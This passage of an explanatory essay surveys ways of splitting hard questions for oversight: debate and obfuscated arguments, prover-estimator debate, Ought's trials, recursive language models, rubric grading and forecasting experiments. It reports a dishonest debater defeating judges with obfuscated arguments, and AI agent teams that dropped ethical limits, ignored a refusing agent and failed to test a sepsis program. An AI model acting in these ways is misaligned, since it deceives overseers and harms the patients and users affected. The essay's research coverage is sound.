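Even when every copy is honest, someone has to be able to notice a false step, and Barnes and Christiano found that this can be impossible in practice. They were testing debate, a related method in which two AIs argue for different answers and split their claims into smaller ones, and a person judges a small claim at the end. People played the AIs, and the questions were physics problems that were hard for the judges. The dishonest debater could often make an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could say where the mistake was. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*.

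One way to defend a false claim F comes from formal logic. The defender picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of the two is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. Doing the same to each of these gives four statements, one of which is false. After ten rounds, only one of the 1,024 statements is false.

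Suppose a judge has time to check 20 of the argument's statements at random, which gives about a 2 per cent chance of finding the false one. An honest argument of the same length would always pass, so 20 clean checks should raise the judge's confidence in the argument only from 50 per cent to 50.5 per cent. If the conclusion could fail only when at least a tenth of the statements were false, 20 checks would find a false one about 88 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is small enough to search, or robust enough that it would take many errors to overturn it. They doubt that many important decisions have such arguments.

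In the transit case, a cost comparison might contain a thousand plausible items and give the tunnel a lower total than the bus lanes. Data from similar projects might show an AI that the total must be wrong, but not which items are responsible. Barnes explained that the equivalent problem in amplification arises when a question is split into smaller ones that include some the model can't answer. Without unpacking the entire tree of questions, the overseer can't always tell a bad tree that gives a wrong answer from a good tree that gives a right one.

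Banning arguments that look like this would also rule out some honest ones. In one honest physics argument, the debaters had around 30 statements after writing out less than half the tree. Their largest disagreement about any statement at the bottom was whether its probability was nearly 100 per cent or 96 per cent. A judge would need implausibly fine judgement to choose correctly. Barnes had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments, so the experiments are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

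A person can check every line of a short argument, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why this approach fails in general. An AI's own reasoning may be quite short, while a version broken into steps that a person can judge is too long for the AI to write out. The overseer then has to follow one path through the tree of smaller questions, and will usually miss a flaw on another path.

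### Betting on where the error is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules of debate so that nobody has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, answers the question and splits it into a few subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low, says which, and splits that subclaim in turn. This continues until a claim is small enough for a person to judge.

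At each level, the protocol compares the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with the answer its new probabilities imply. The prover gains the difference if it correctly predicted whether the new answer would be higher or lower, and loses that amount otherwise. At the lowest level, the person's verdict replaces the new probabilities.

Suppose the prover defends a false claim with four subclaims, one of them false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 75 per cent chance of being true, and the person can judge each one directly. If the prover says that 75 per cent is too low for one of them, it gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 the fourth time, so on average it gains nothing. Saying "too high" does no better. If all four were true and the prover knew it, it would gain 0.25 every time by saying "too low".

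Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results of this kind for a tree with d levels, using a number ρ that measures how delicate the argument is. On nearly all questions, a prover that knows the answers to all its subclaims and has a suitably stable argument can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. For any prover, there is also an estimator that keeps the prover's average earnings to at most

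P/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where P is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the honest prover can expect at least 1/256. A prover that is wrong 40 per cent of the time can earn no more than 0.6/256 plus the margin. The difference is small, but it rewards correct answers, and the estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover to maintain it.

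The number ρ is defined so that if each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the answer built from them has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of asking whether most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of them do, critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold is much more fragile. Its ρ is 1,000, because one step could be certain to be wrong even though each step has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being that one.

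A transit verdict is stable if the bus lanes win on most counts and by a wide margin. It is delicate if the designs are close, or if the verdict depends on one threshold for passenger numbers. An honest prover with only a delicate argument will lose, because the protocol cannot distinguish it from a dishonest prover with an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano had wanted to tell the two apart. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead make both lose, so the overseer avoids being fooled but misses some correct answers. They suggest that formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line, could cover mathematical claims, leaving debate for questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

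Each split also has to produce only a few subclaims, because the bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but doesn't provide a way to train one, since the construction uses the true answers at every step. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

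The theorem also assumes that the person's verdict on each of the smallest claims is correct. This is reasonable when the claim is about last year's passengers or the price of a finished tunnel. If the claim is that passenger numbers will keep growing by 2 per cent a year, the person can only offer an opinion, and the proof then rewards agreement with that opinion.

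## Trials in which people and models each worked on one part

Arguments about how finely people can split a question need testing, and since 2018 researchers have run a number of trials, first with people and later with language models. In almost every trial, researchers could quickly check how well the splitting had worked, because somebody already had the right answer or a rater supplied a score in its place. Because they relied on quick checks, none of the trials covered a long-run outcome. Most dealt with work that is too large for one person or model to take in, and a few with qualities that can't be measured. Forecasting studies, where the answer arrives later, are the obvious place to look for evidence on long-run outcomes.

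### Programming in relays

Ought, a research organisation founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, ran the early trials with people. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts from a tree much like HCH, in which each person has 15 minutes and can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves. It was unclear which tasks such a tree could never do. Ought hoped to record people's small steps and train models to imitate them, as iterated amplification requires.

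Between September and November 2018, Ought tried a simple version with programmers. Each player spent ten minutes on a puzzle like those on Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing code, and then passed the code and notes to a new player. Most players did not have time to both understand the whole problem and add something useful, so they relied on small tasks that earlier players had set out. According to *solving math problems by relay*, a later write-up on LessWrong, groups solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

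One player described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading took the whole ten minutes. The player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Finding a bug was much harder to hand over, because it often requires understanding both the problem and the code. In at least one document, players proposed that some of them only tidy the notes for whoever came next.

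The organiser thought the relay showed little about factored cognition in general. The groups found the problems hard, but the cause could have been the choice of problems, the teams or the software. The players also worked one after another, so the relay did not test a tree in which many people answer separate questions. It did reproduce the difficulty of a task too large for any one worker to finish in the time they have. Nobody had to judge quality, because a puzzle of this type has a single correct answer.

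### Judging a claim without reading the text

Ought's next experiments were about how to judge answers without waiting for long-run outcomes. In a 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller pointed out that the results of supporting a charitable cause can take ten years or longer to arrive, and that people then still have to interpret them. Someone who wants good advice today therefore has to judge the reasoning behind it, which is hard when the adviser knows much more. He proposed *factored evaluation*, which splits the question of which answer is better into pieces that a person can judge.

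In his demonstration, the experts had read a long article about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. One expert tried to answer questions honestly, and another tried to trick a judge who had not read the article. The judge had to decide whether the plan failed because of fundamental problems or because military commanders opposed it. By asking for the best argument on one side, and then whether each claim in it was true, the judge could narrow the question to a choice between two quotations about a small test boat. The judge could make that choice without knowing about the project.

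Stuhlmüller hoped to have fairly conclusive evidence on a limited set of questions within about a year. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which Ought (2020) published the following January, was less conclusive than that. In the study, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true, or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert backed the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a different expert added quotations against it. Judges never saw the review. Some saw one subclaim with its quotations and rated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and rated how likely the main claim would be if the subclaims were true. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

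The analysis covered 2,722 judgements and 49 claims, 24 of them true. Judges who saw only the bare claim did no better than chance. With subclaims and quotations, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it judged 69 per cent of claims correctly. With quotations but no subclaims, it judged 65 per cent correctly, and Ought could not tell whether the difference was real.

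These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought chose the pass mark and the way of pooling ratings after seeing the data. With a more ordinary choice, accuracy fell to 59 per cent. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and when every step must pass, one wrong rejection is enough to reject a true claim. If judges wrongly reject a sound step one time in five, a true claim with four steps passes only 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent, of the time.

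With the more ordinary settings, the method accepted nine false claims. In eight of them, the judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims all sounded right, but the reviewer was actually pleased by the film's artistic view of history. The opposing expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, which cannot show that something is missing.

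The same settings rejected 12 true claims, half of them because the evidence was indirect. In one review, a whole paragraph made the reviewer's approval of a film clear, but no single sentence stated it, and a few short quotations did not convey it. A planner who asks whether a district will be a better place to live could have the same trouble if the answer depends on many facts taken together.

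The study reproduced the problem of size by showing each judge only a few hundred characters of a review that might run to 5,000. The conditions were favourable because Ought's own staff wrote the claims and arguments and looked for claims that suited a small tree. Ought, which later changed direction, hoped that trees five levels deep would work for many more claims.

### Models that answer each part separately

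Language models made it easier to run such trials on far more questions. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, asked whether splitting a question into parts makes a model's written reasoning a better guide to why it gave its answer. This concerns one of the two requirements for a faithful decomposition, that the final answer depends on the parts.

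An Anthropic model answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether one band formed before another, using three methods. In the usual method, *chain of thought*, the model reasons step by step in a single text. In the fully split method, the model writes subquestions, answers each in a fresh context that leaves out the original question, and then answers the original question from the list of results. An intermediate method also uses subquestions but keeps everything in one text.

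| Measure (per cent, or percentage points) | Step by step, one text | Subquestions, one text | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers that changed after someone inserted a mistake | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Without any written reasoning, the model scored 79.7 per cent when it had worked examples to follow. Answering the subquestions in separate contexts therefore kept only about a third of the gain from step-by-step reasoning. But the answers depended much more on the written steps than they did with ordinary reasoning. When the researchers put a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there, its final answer changed more than three times as often. The model also resisted a wrong suggestion from the user, because the copies that answered the subquestions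 had not seen it.

When an answer depends on its parts, a mistake in a part also becomes a mistake in the answer. This dependence helps if someone checks the parts, since correcting one will correct the answer, but otherwise it only makes the system more fragile. Some subquestions also made no sense to a copy of the model that couldn't see the original question, and the model sometimes asked them again without fixing them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one model, had no way to observe its actual reasoning, and found no clear difference between the methods on another kind of bias. Their questions were short and had known answers, so the study involved none of the three difficulties in measuring an outcome, but it tested something an overseer would need when facing any of them.

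### Copies that read pieces of a long text

Splitting may have lowered accuracy in 2023 partly because a single copy could easily handle the whole question. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, gave models far longer or denser texts. The text sits in a programming environment, and the model at first sees little more than the text's length and opening words. It writes code to search the text or cut it up, and can send each piece with a question to another model. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes such a call to another model as opening a local context for a subproblem and returning only the answer.

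The team varied the recursion depth. At depth 0 the model can only use code, at depth 1 it can also consult other models, and at greater depths those models can split their pieces further. In the GPT-5 experiments, the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the subquestions. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Top model and task | No environment | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
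| GPT-5, finding facts in 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, labelling and counting entries | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, comparing pairs of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, labelling and counting entries | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, comparing pairs of entries | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

Finding facts in the documents needed almost no splitting. The collection was too long for GPT-5 to read, but a program that searched it did nearly as well as one that also consulted other models. Splitting helped when almost every line affected the answer. It helped most with comparing pairs of entries, even though that text was short enough for GPT-5 to read all at once. For Qwen3-Coder, more than one level of splitting usually made results on these tasks worse, because it often wrote faulty code and the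 models below it repeated the errors.

How the problems were split also made a large difference. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7 on its own and 50.6 when it could split them. But its score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 in mathematics and from 40.4 to 11.0 in computer science. After the researchers added hints on how to divide the problems, these scores rose to 32.0 and 46.0. Amplification assumes that the person in charge can see how to divide a task, and the model lacked that skill here.

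In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated some of the tests with two other models and 20 questions per condition. Kimi K2, which already handled long texts well, scored 86.6 on labelling and counting without splitting, 60.0 with one level of splitting and 55.0 with two. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0 to 42.1 with one level, then fell to 33.7 with two. The zero is misleading, because in a run with that score the model had found the answers but not written them in the required form. On a simple search for a phrase, two levels cut DeepSeek's score from 100 to 70 and raised the average time from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. In one case the model had to find "magic numbers" hidden in the text but instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which it knew from training.

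These are the best results so far for work too large to take in, and the gains are biggest where an answer depends on many parts of the text at once. All of the tasks had answer keys. The experiments measured accuracy and cost, but did not include the 2023 tests of whether the final answer depends on the subanswers.

### Checklists as split judgements

Developers of AI tests now use decomposition on a large scale, through graded checklists called rubrics. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that a single overall score hides the judge's reasons and that irrelevant cues can sway the judge. It says a judge who checks separate criteria can be more consistent and can explain the result.

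*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) is one of the largest examples. AI agents had to reproduce the findings of 20 machine learning papers from scratch, and grading one attempt could take a human expert tens of hours. The team worked with an author of each paper to split "the agent has reproduced this paper" into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each of the lowest-level ones, called leaves, in under 15 minutes. There were 8,316 leaves in total. Each leaf passes or fails, and each requirement above the leaves gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

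A model graded each attempt for about $66. Its F1 score against expert graders was 0.83, where 1 means it passed exactly the items that should pass, and random grading gets 0.49. Its input was the paper, the full checklist and the files it ranked as most relevant, so it had much more context than Ought's judges.

The tree also relies on the rule that an attempt which satisfies every smaller requirement satisfies the larger one. The comparison with expert graders tested the marking of the leaves, not this rule. Starace and colleagues did show that the choice of leaves can change the scores considerably. A cheaper version of the test drops the items that require running the code and keeps only those about whether it looks right, which cuts the cost of grading by about 85 per cent. For one OpenAI model, o1, the correlation between scores on the two versions was only 0.48, so the cheaper items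 are a fairly weak proxy for the rest.

### What the checklists leave out

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites an experiment in which replacing scale ratings with a checklist of yes-or-no questions raised the average agreement among twelve judge models by 0.45. It also cites one in which models covered more than two-thirds of an expert checklist on average, but the best of them scored only 33.4 out of 100 on the task itself. Covering the checklist was only weakly related to getting the answer right.

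In medicine, *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) traces part of the problem to errors that no checklist item covers. The researchers put errors into medical answers and had clinicians judge how serious they were. Many of the errors could have changed a diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the least well detected, although the clinicians agreed unanimously about some of them. The checklists worked best when an item happened to ask about the fact that was wrong. A transit tree with no question about rising rents would fail in the same way.

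A checklist can also contain the right items but weight them badly. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 48 expert-written checklists for two well-known AI tests. In 10 of them, more of the score went to requirements that a panel of experts considered less essential.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared checklists with whole judgements of legal work. A court's verdict is a poor measure of a legal brief, because a strong brief may lose when the facts are bad. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 realistic legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored answers against an expert checklist, and also said which of two answers they preferred. The ranking from the preferences had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the ranking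 from the checklists. The preferences also took less than half the time. The gap in accuracy was smaller for single judgements, where lawyers ranked a pair correctly 66.9 per cent of the time by preference and 54.2 per cent by checklist.

The comparison changes two things at once, which weakens its apparent evidence against splitting. The preferences were judgements of the whole answer, and they were also relative. People have long been known to compare two things more reliably than they score one, and Christiano's argument for asking an overseer to compare two actions makes the same point. A fairer test of decomposition would have lawyers compare two answers on each checklist item. The "right" order was also the one the prompts were written to produce, which a senior lawyer had reviewed as realistic. Even so, this is one of the few trials of a quality that no later measurement will reveal,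 and judging the parts did much worse than judging the whole. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, lists weighing, judgement and persuasiveness as qualities that may be impossible to capture with criteria fixed in advance.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A separate context protected the 2023 model from a misleading hint, but it can also keep a worker from seeing something it needs to know. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. The teams did better on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. Agents given a narrow subproblem dropped the ethical limits that applied to the whole job. In the consulting tasks, when one agent refused to take part, the others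 stopped emailing it and carried on. Refusals by single agents explained only about 22 per cent of the gap between single agents and teams for the main model, and human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also found a gap.

Several of the same researchers then looked for the cause. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average, but it could not do both. Either one agent did the job alone, or a manager split it among eight coders running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower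 than the single agent's. The test set had 28 sepsis patients, so the team's program would have left 16 or 17 more of them untreated. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

Much of the gap came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only about 4 points higher among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and trying to fix. The 4-point figure comes from a statistical adjustment, not an experiment on the behaviours themselves, and it relies on another model's reading of the transcripts. On a second programming task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview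 had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. The three behaviours consistently explained the gap on that task for only one model.

Many natural remedies did not work reliably. On the sepsis task, having agents review each other's code was not enough, even with instructions to look for safety problems, and neither was telling every coder that they were personally responsible. A group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one coder responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. The written requirements seem to have made each part more cautious but did not make agents check more, while the coder in charge restored the checking. On the news task, combining the two changes brought every model close to its single-agent score except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points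 short.

In the programming tasks, Srinivasan and colleagues used labels in the data to count the patients or articles the program got wrong, so the trial tested dividing work into parts, not waiting for outcomes. How many missed patients would justify a given saving is a value judgement, and they took the single agent's choice as the standard. Ten consulting tasks had no such labels, so a model scored the ethics of each proposal against criteria from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. They tested only Claude models.

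The sepsis team had a manager who knew the full task, but the gap still appeared. The manager divided the work and handed it out, and nobody was assigned to test the finished program. An amplified overseer also has one person in charge of the whole, who asks the subquestions and writes the verdict. A planner who splits the transit question and collects the answers would be in much the same position as the manager, unless someone also has to ask whether the verdict as a whole makes sense for the city.

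## Estimating the parts, and what forecasting experiments show

Even an overseer who checks the verdict as a whole needs decent answers to the leaf questions, and many of those in the transit tree require a number that nobody has on record. More than forty years before anyone proposed amplification, psychologists were testing whether splitting such a number into parts improves estimates of it. In the usual experiment, one group estimates a quantity directly, another estimates its parts, and the researchers compare both results with the true value.

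### Estimating a quantity from its parts

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students at the Wharton School to estimate up to five quantities, including how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half the students gave a number directly. The others estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those that owned a Polaroid, the packs each owner used in a year and the share of that film that was colour. Simple arithmetic then gave the final answer. The first group could have split the question too, but few wrote down any calculations.

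The researchers scored each answer by its *error ratio*, the larger of the estimate and the true value, divided by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1. If the true value is 10, answers of 2 and 50 both score 5.

In 13 comparisons across three groups of students, splitting a question into parts did significantly better than answering it directly in nine and worse in one. When students estimated how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969, 64 per cent of the direct answers were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 per cent of the answers built from parts. Splitting helped most where students knew least. They could already guess the number of American families fairly well, and in one group the median error ratio for that question was 1.3 with or without splitting.

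On the hardest question, students had to estimate how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia high schools sent in for a radio station's contest. Splitting the question into parts cut one group's median error ratio from 831 to 148, but the estimates were still far off. The true number was 66.5 million. The published paper misprinted it as 66.5 billion, and *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reports that later papers repeated the wrong figure without questioning it.

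### When splitting makes the answer worse

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that the gain from splitting a question depended on the size of the numbers. People have little feel for hundreds of millions, and splitting the question lets them think about more familiar quantities, such as how many cigarettes a smoker smokes in a day. They checked this against the 1975 results and an experiment by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval*. Six of the 1988 questions had very large answers on which people disagreed widely. The typical error ratio on these was 99.3 for people who estimated the whole and 3.0 for people who worked from parts. On five questions with smaller answers and little disagreement, such as the number of physicians, splitting raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3.

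They then ran their own experiment with 280 people recruited through advertisements in the University of Oregon's newspaper. Each person estimated either whole quantities or their parts. The table gives each group's average error ratio, using the geometric mean so that a few wild answers don't dominate.

| Quantity | True value | Estimated whole | Estimated in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
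| US presidents so far | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
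| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.24 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting helped with five of the six large quantities and hurt with three of the four small ones. Chance could easily explain half of these differences, but it is a poor explanation for the gains on the coin, the area, the accidents and the wheat, or for the loss on Argentine immigrants. The evidence that splitting can hurt therefore comes mostly from the immigrants question, although estimates for the four small quantities taken together were also significantly worse with splitting.

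People rated their knowledge of Argentine immigration and of world wheat production almost equally low, at 2.15 and 2.24 on a scale from 1 to 10. Splitting the question cut the error ratio for wheat to less than a sixth of what it had been, but raised the ratio for immigration nearly tenfold. So knowing little about a subject is not a good enough reason to split a question about it.

MacGregor and Armstrong gave three conditions for usefully splitting an estimate into parts. The whole quantity has to be hard to estimate. People's relative errors on the parts have to be smaller than their relative error on the whole. The errors on the parts should also not tend strongly in the same direction, because multiplying two parts that are each 20 per cent too high gives a product 44 per cent too high.

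The wheat question met all three conditions. When people estimated the harvest directly, the 75th-percentile answer was about 2,000 times the 25th-percentile answer. With the split, the ratio was about 8. Direct answers to the immigrant question were less scattered, with a ratio of 10, but each part was as uncertain as the whole and the errors were not independent, and the ratio for answers rebuilt from the parts was about 140. One of the parts involved the population of the United States, which the researchers had expected people to know, but the median guess was off by a factor of nearly two. A planner, or an AI with a search tool, would look that number up, and splitting is safer when many of the leaf questions can be answered that way.

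### Choosing a method without knowing the answer

An overseer judging long-run outcomes can't check direct estimates and estimates built from parts against the truth before choosing between them. MacGregor and Armstrong proposed a procedure that doesn't require knowing the right answers. A small group first estimates the quantity directly. If the estimates vary widely and the top quarter averages seven digits or more, one tries splitting the quantity into parts, and keeps the split only if the estimates built from those parts are less scattered than the direct ones.

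Someone following this procedure on the ten questions, judging by the scatter of the final answers, would have picked the better method eight times. This test favors the procedure, since the researchers worked it out from the same data. It failed on the coin question and on the car accidents question, where splitting helped most. The true number of accidents was 24.1 million. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from 100,000 to about 1.5 million, while that of the answers built from parts ran from about 1.2 million to 63 million. The direct guesses were closer together, but nearly all of them were far too low. Agreement among copies of a model could mislead an overseer in the same way.

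The improved answers were still rough. Only 9.0 per cent of the answers built from parts came within 10 per cent of the true value, compared with 10.9 per cent of the direct answers. People had put their chance of coming that close at 32.6 per cent with the split and 38.9 per cent without it. Splitting turned absurd answers into usable orders of magnitude and made people slightly less overconfident, but it did not produce precise numbers. If the underground line is really 15 per cent more useful than the bus lanes, estimates of this quality would not reveal it.

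### Splitting a probability

Many leaf questions ask how likely something is, and a probability can also be split. One way is to pick a condition B and estimate the chance of the event E with and without it:

P(E) = P(B) × P(E given B) + (1 − P(B)) × P(E given not B).

Suppose a planner wants the chance that the tunnel goes over budget. If the chance of hitting groundwater is 30 per cent, and the chance of an overrun is 90 per cent with groundwater and 40 per cent without, the answer is (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.4), or 55 per cent. *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities* (1996) reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions with and without splitting them this way. The split answers were more accurate and changed less when students retook the questionnaire. Its proposed explanation is that the arithmetic averages out random errors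 and pulls back probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1.

Adding conditions does not always improve a forecast, because each added case requires someone to estimate another probability and may provide little information about the event. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) analyzes this trade-off mathematically. Splitting may never help, always help, or help only near the best number of cases, depending on how quickly the estimates get worse as cases are added.

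Another way to split a probability is to list the ways an event could happen, estimate each one and add them up. This risks what psychologists call the unpacking effect, in which people tend to give an event a higher probability when its description spells out the cases. A planner might put the chance that the tunnel opens a year late at 30 per cent. Asked separately about a delay caused mainly by groundwater, a strike, a funding gap or something else, the same planner might answer 15, 10, 15 and 15 per cent, which adds up to 55. Each case brings its own reasons to mind, and nothing makes the total match the first answer. Splitting on a single condition is safer in this respect because the two weights add up to 1, so the result has to lie between the two conditional probabilities.

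A tree of risks for a transit system is a list of this second kind. If the overseer asks about twenty dangers of the tunnel and five of the bus lanes, the tunnel may look more dangerous only because someone wrote down more ways for it to fail.

### Language models with subquestions

Language models can now answer forecasting questions in bulk, so researchers can test splitting on events that had not happened when the model made its forecast. They usually score the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25.

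Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025, all due to be settled by the end of December. One asked whether the United States would record at least 2,000 measles cases that year. For 500 of the questions, an agent wrote three to five subquestions, and GPT-5 researched and forecast each one. Gemini 3 Pro then made two forecasts of each main question, one from the original research alone and one that also drew on the subquestions and their answers. The subquestions improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, a bit more than half the 0.015 gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on the full set of questions.

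It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from splitting the questions, because the agents did more research for the forecasts with subquestions, and did it two days after the first round. No comparison had them put the same extra effort into the original question. The 95 per cent intervals around the two scores overlap heavily (0.122 to 0.161 without subquestions and 0.115 to 0.149 with them), but this makes the result look weaker than it is, because both forecasts covered the same questions. When Bosse and colleagues redrew the questions at random 10,000 times, the version with subquestions scored better 94.4 per cent of the time. They call the improvement significant, though it falls just short of the usual 95 per cent standard.

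The Brier score equals the calibration error, minus refinement, plus a term that depends only on how often the events happen. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so about 70 per cent of the events given a 70 per cent chance should happen. Refinement measures how well the forecaster separates events that will happen from those that won't, and higher is better. With subquestions, the calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, but refinement also fell, from 0.091 to 0.083.

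So the whole gain came from more realistic probabilities. In principle, someone with a record of old forecasts could get much of it without subquestions, by replacing each stated probability with the share of past events given that probability that came true. If the subquestions had turned up useful facts that brought forecasters closer to the prediction limit, refinement should have risen. It fell slightly, though the drop is small enough to be noise.

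Telling a model to split the question inside a single reply has helped even less. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability, testing four 2024 models on 100 questions settled that December. The models had no search tool. Their average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227. The table gives the change in Brier score for the prompts relevant to splitting.

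| Instruction to the model | Change in Brier score | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Split the time period | −0.008 | No |
| Split the event | +0.007 | No |
| Make a rough estimate from parts | +0.008 | No |
| Start from a prior probability and update it on the evidence | +0.030 | Yes, worse |
| Name statements that would change the odds, then revise (second study) | +0.023 | Yes, worse |

The first four prompts all pushed the models' forecasts further from 50 per cent. With the plain request, the average forecast was 13 percentage points away. The prompts for splitting an event, splitting the time period and estimating from parts raised this distance to 16 or 17 points, and the prompt for updating a prior raised it to 20. Working through steps seems to have made the models more confident without giving them new information.

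The last prompt in the table, written by experienced human forecasters, contains only half of the formula for a conditional split. The model names two or three statements and gives new odds for the event if each one is true. The prompt leaves out how likely the statements are, and how likely the event is if they are false. Forecasts made with it averaged 50 per cent, while the averages for whole models in the same study ranged from 41.5 to 44.8 per cent. That looks like the unpacking effect, though Schoenegger and colleagues did not test for it.

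### One piece of evidence at a time

Forecasters can also split the evidence and leave the question whole. In *LEAP*, which appeared in September 2026, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected evidence for each question once and then compared two ways of using it. In the ordinary way, a model reads everything together and writes a forecast. In theirs, a separate call to the model sees the question and a single piece of evidence, and judges how strongly that piece supports each possible answer. Another call, which sees no evidence, supplies a prior, meaning the probability of each answer before anyone looks at the evidence. Where there is a reliable history, as with a market price, the prior comes from that instead. A fixed formula then combines the judgements:

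P(answer given all evidence) ∝ P(answer) × P(e₁ given answer) × … × P(eₙ given answer).

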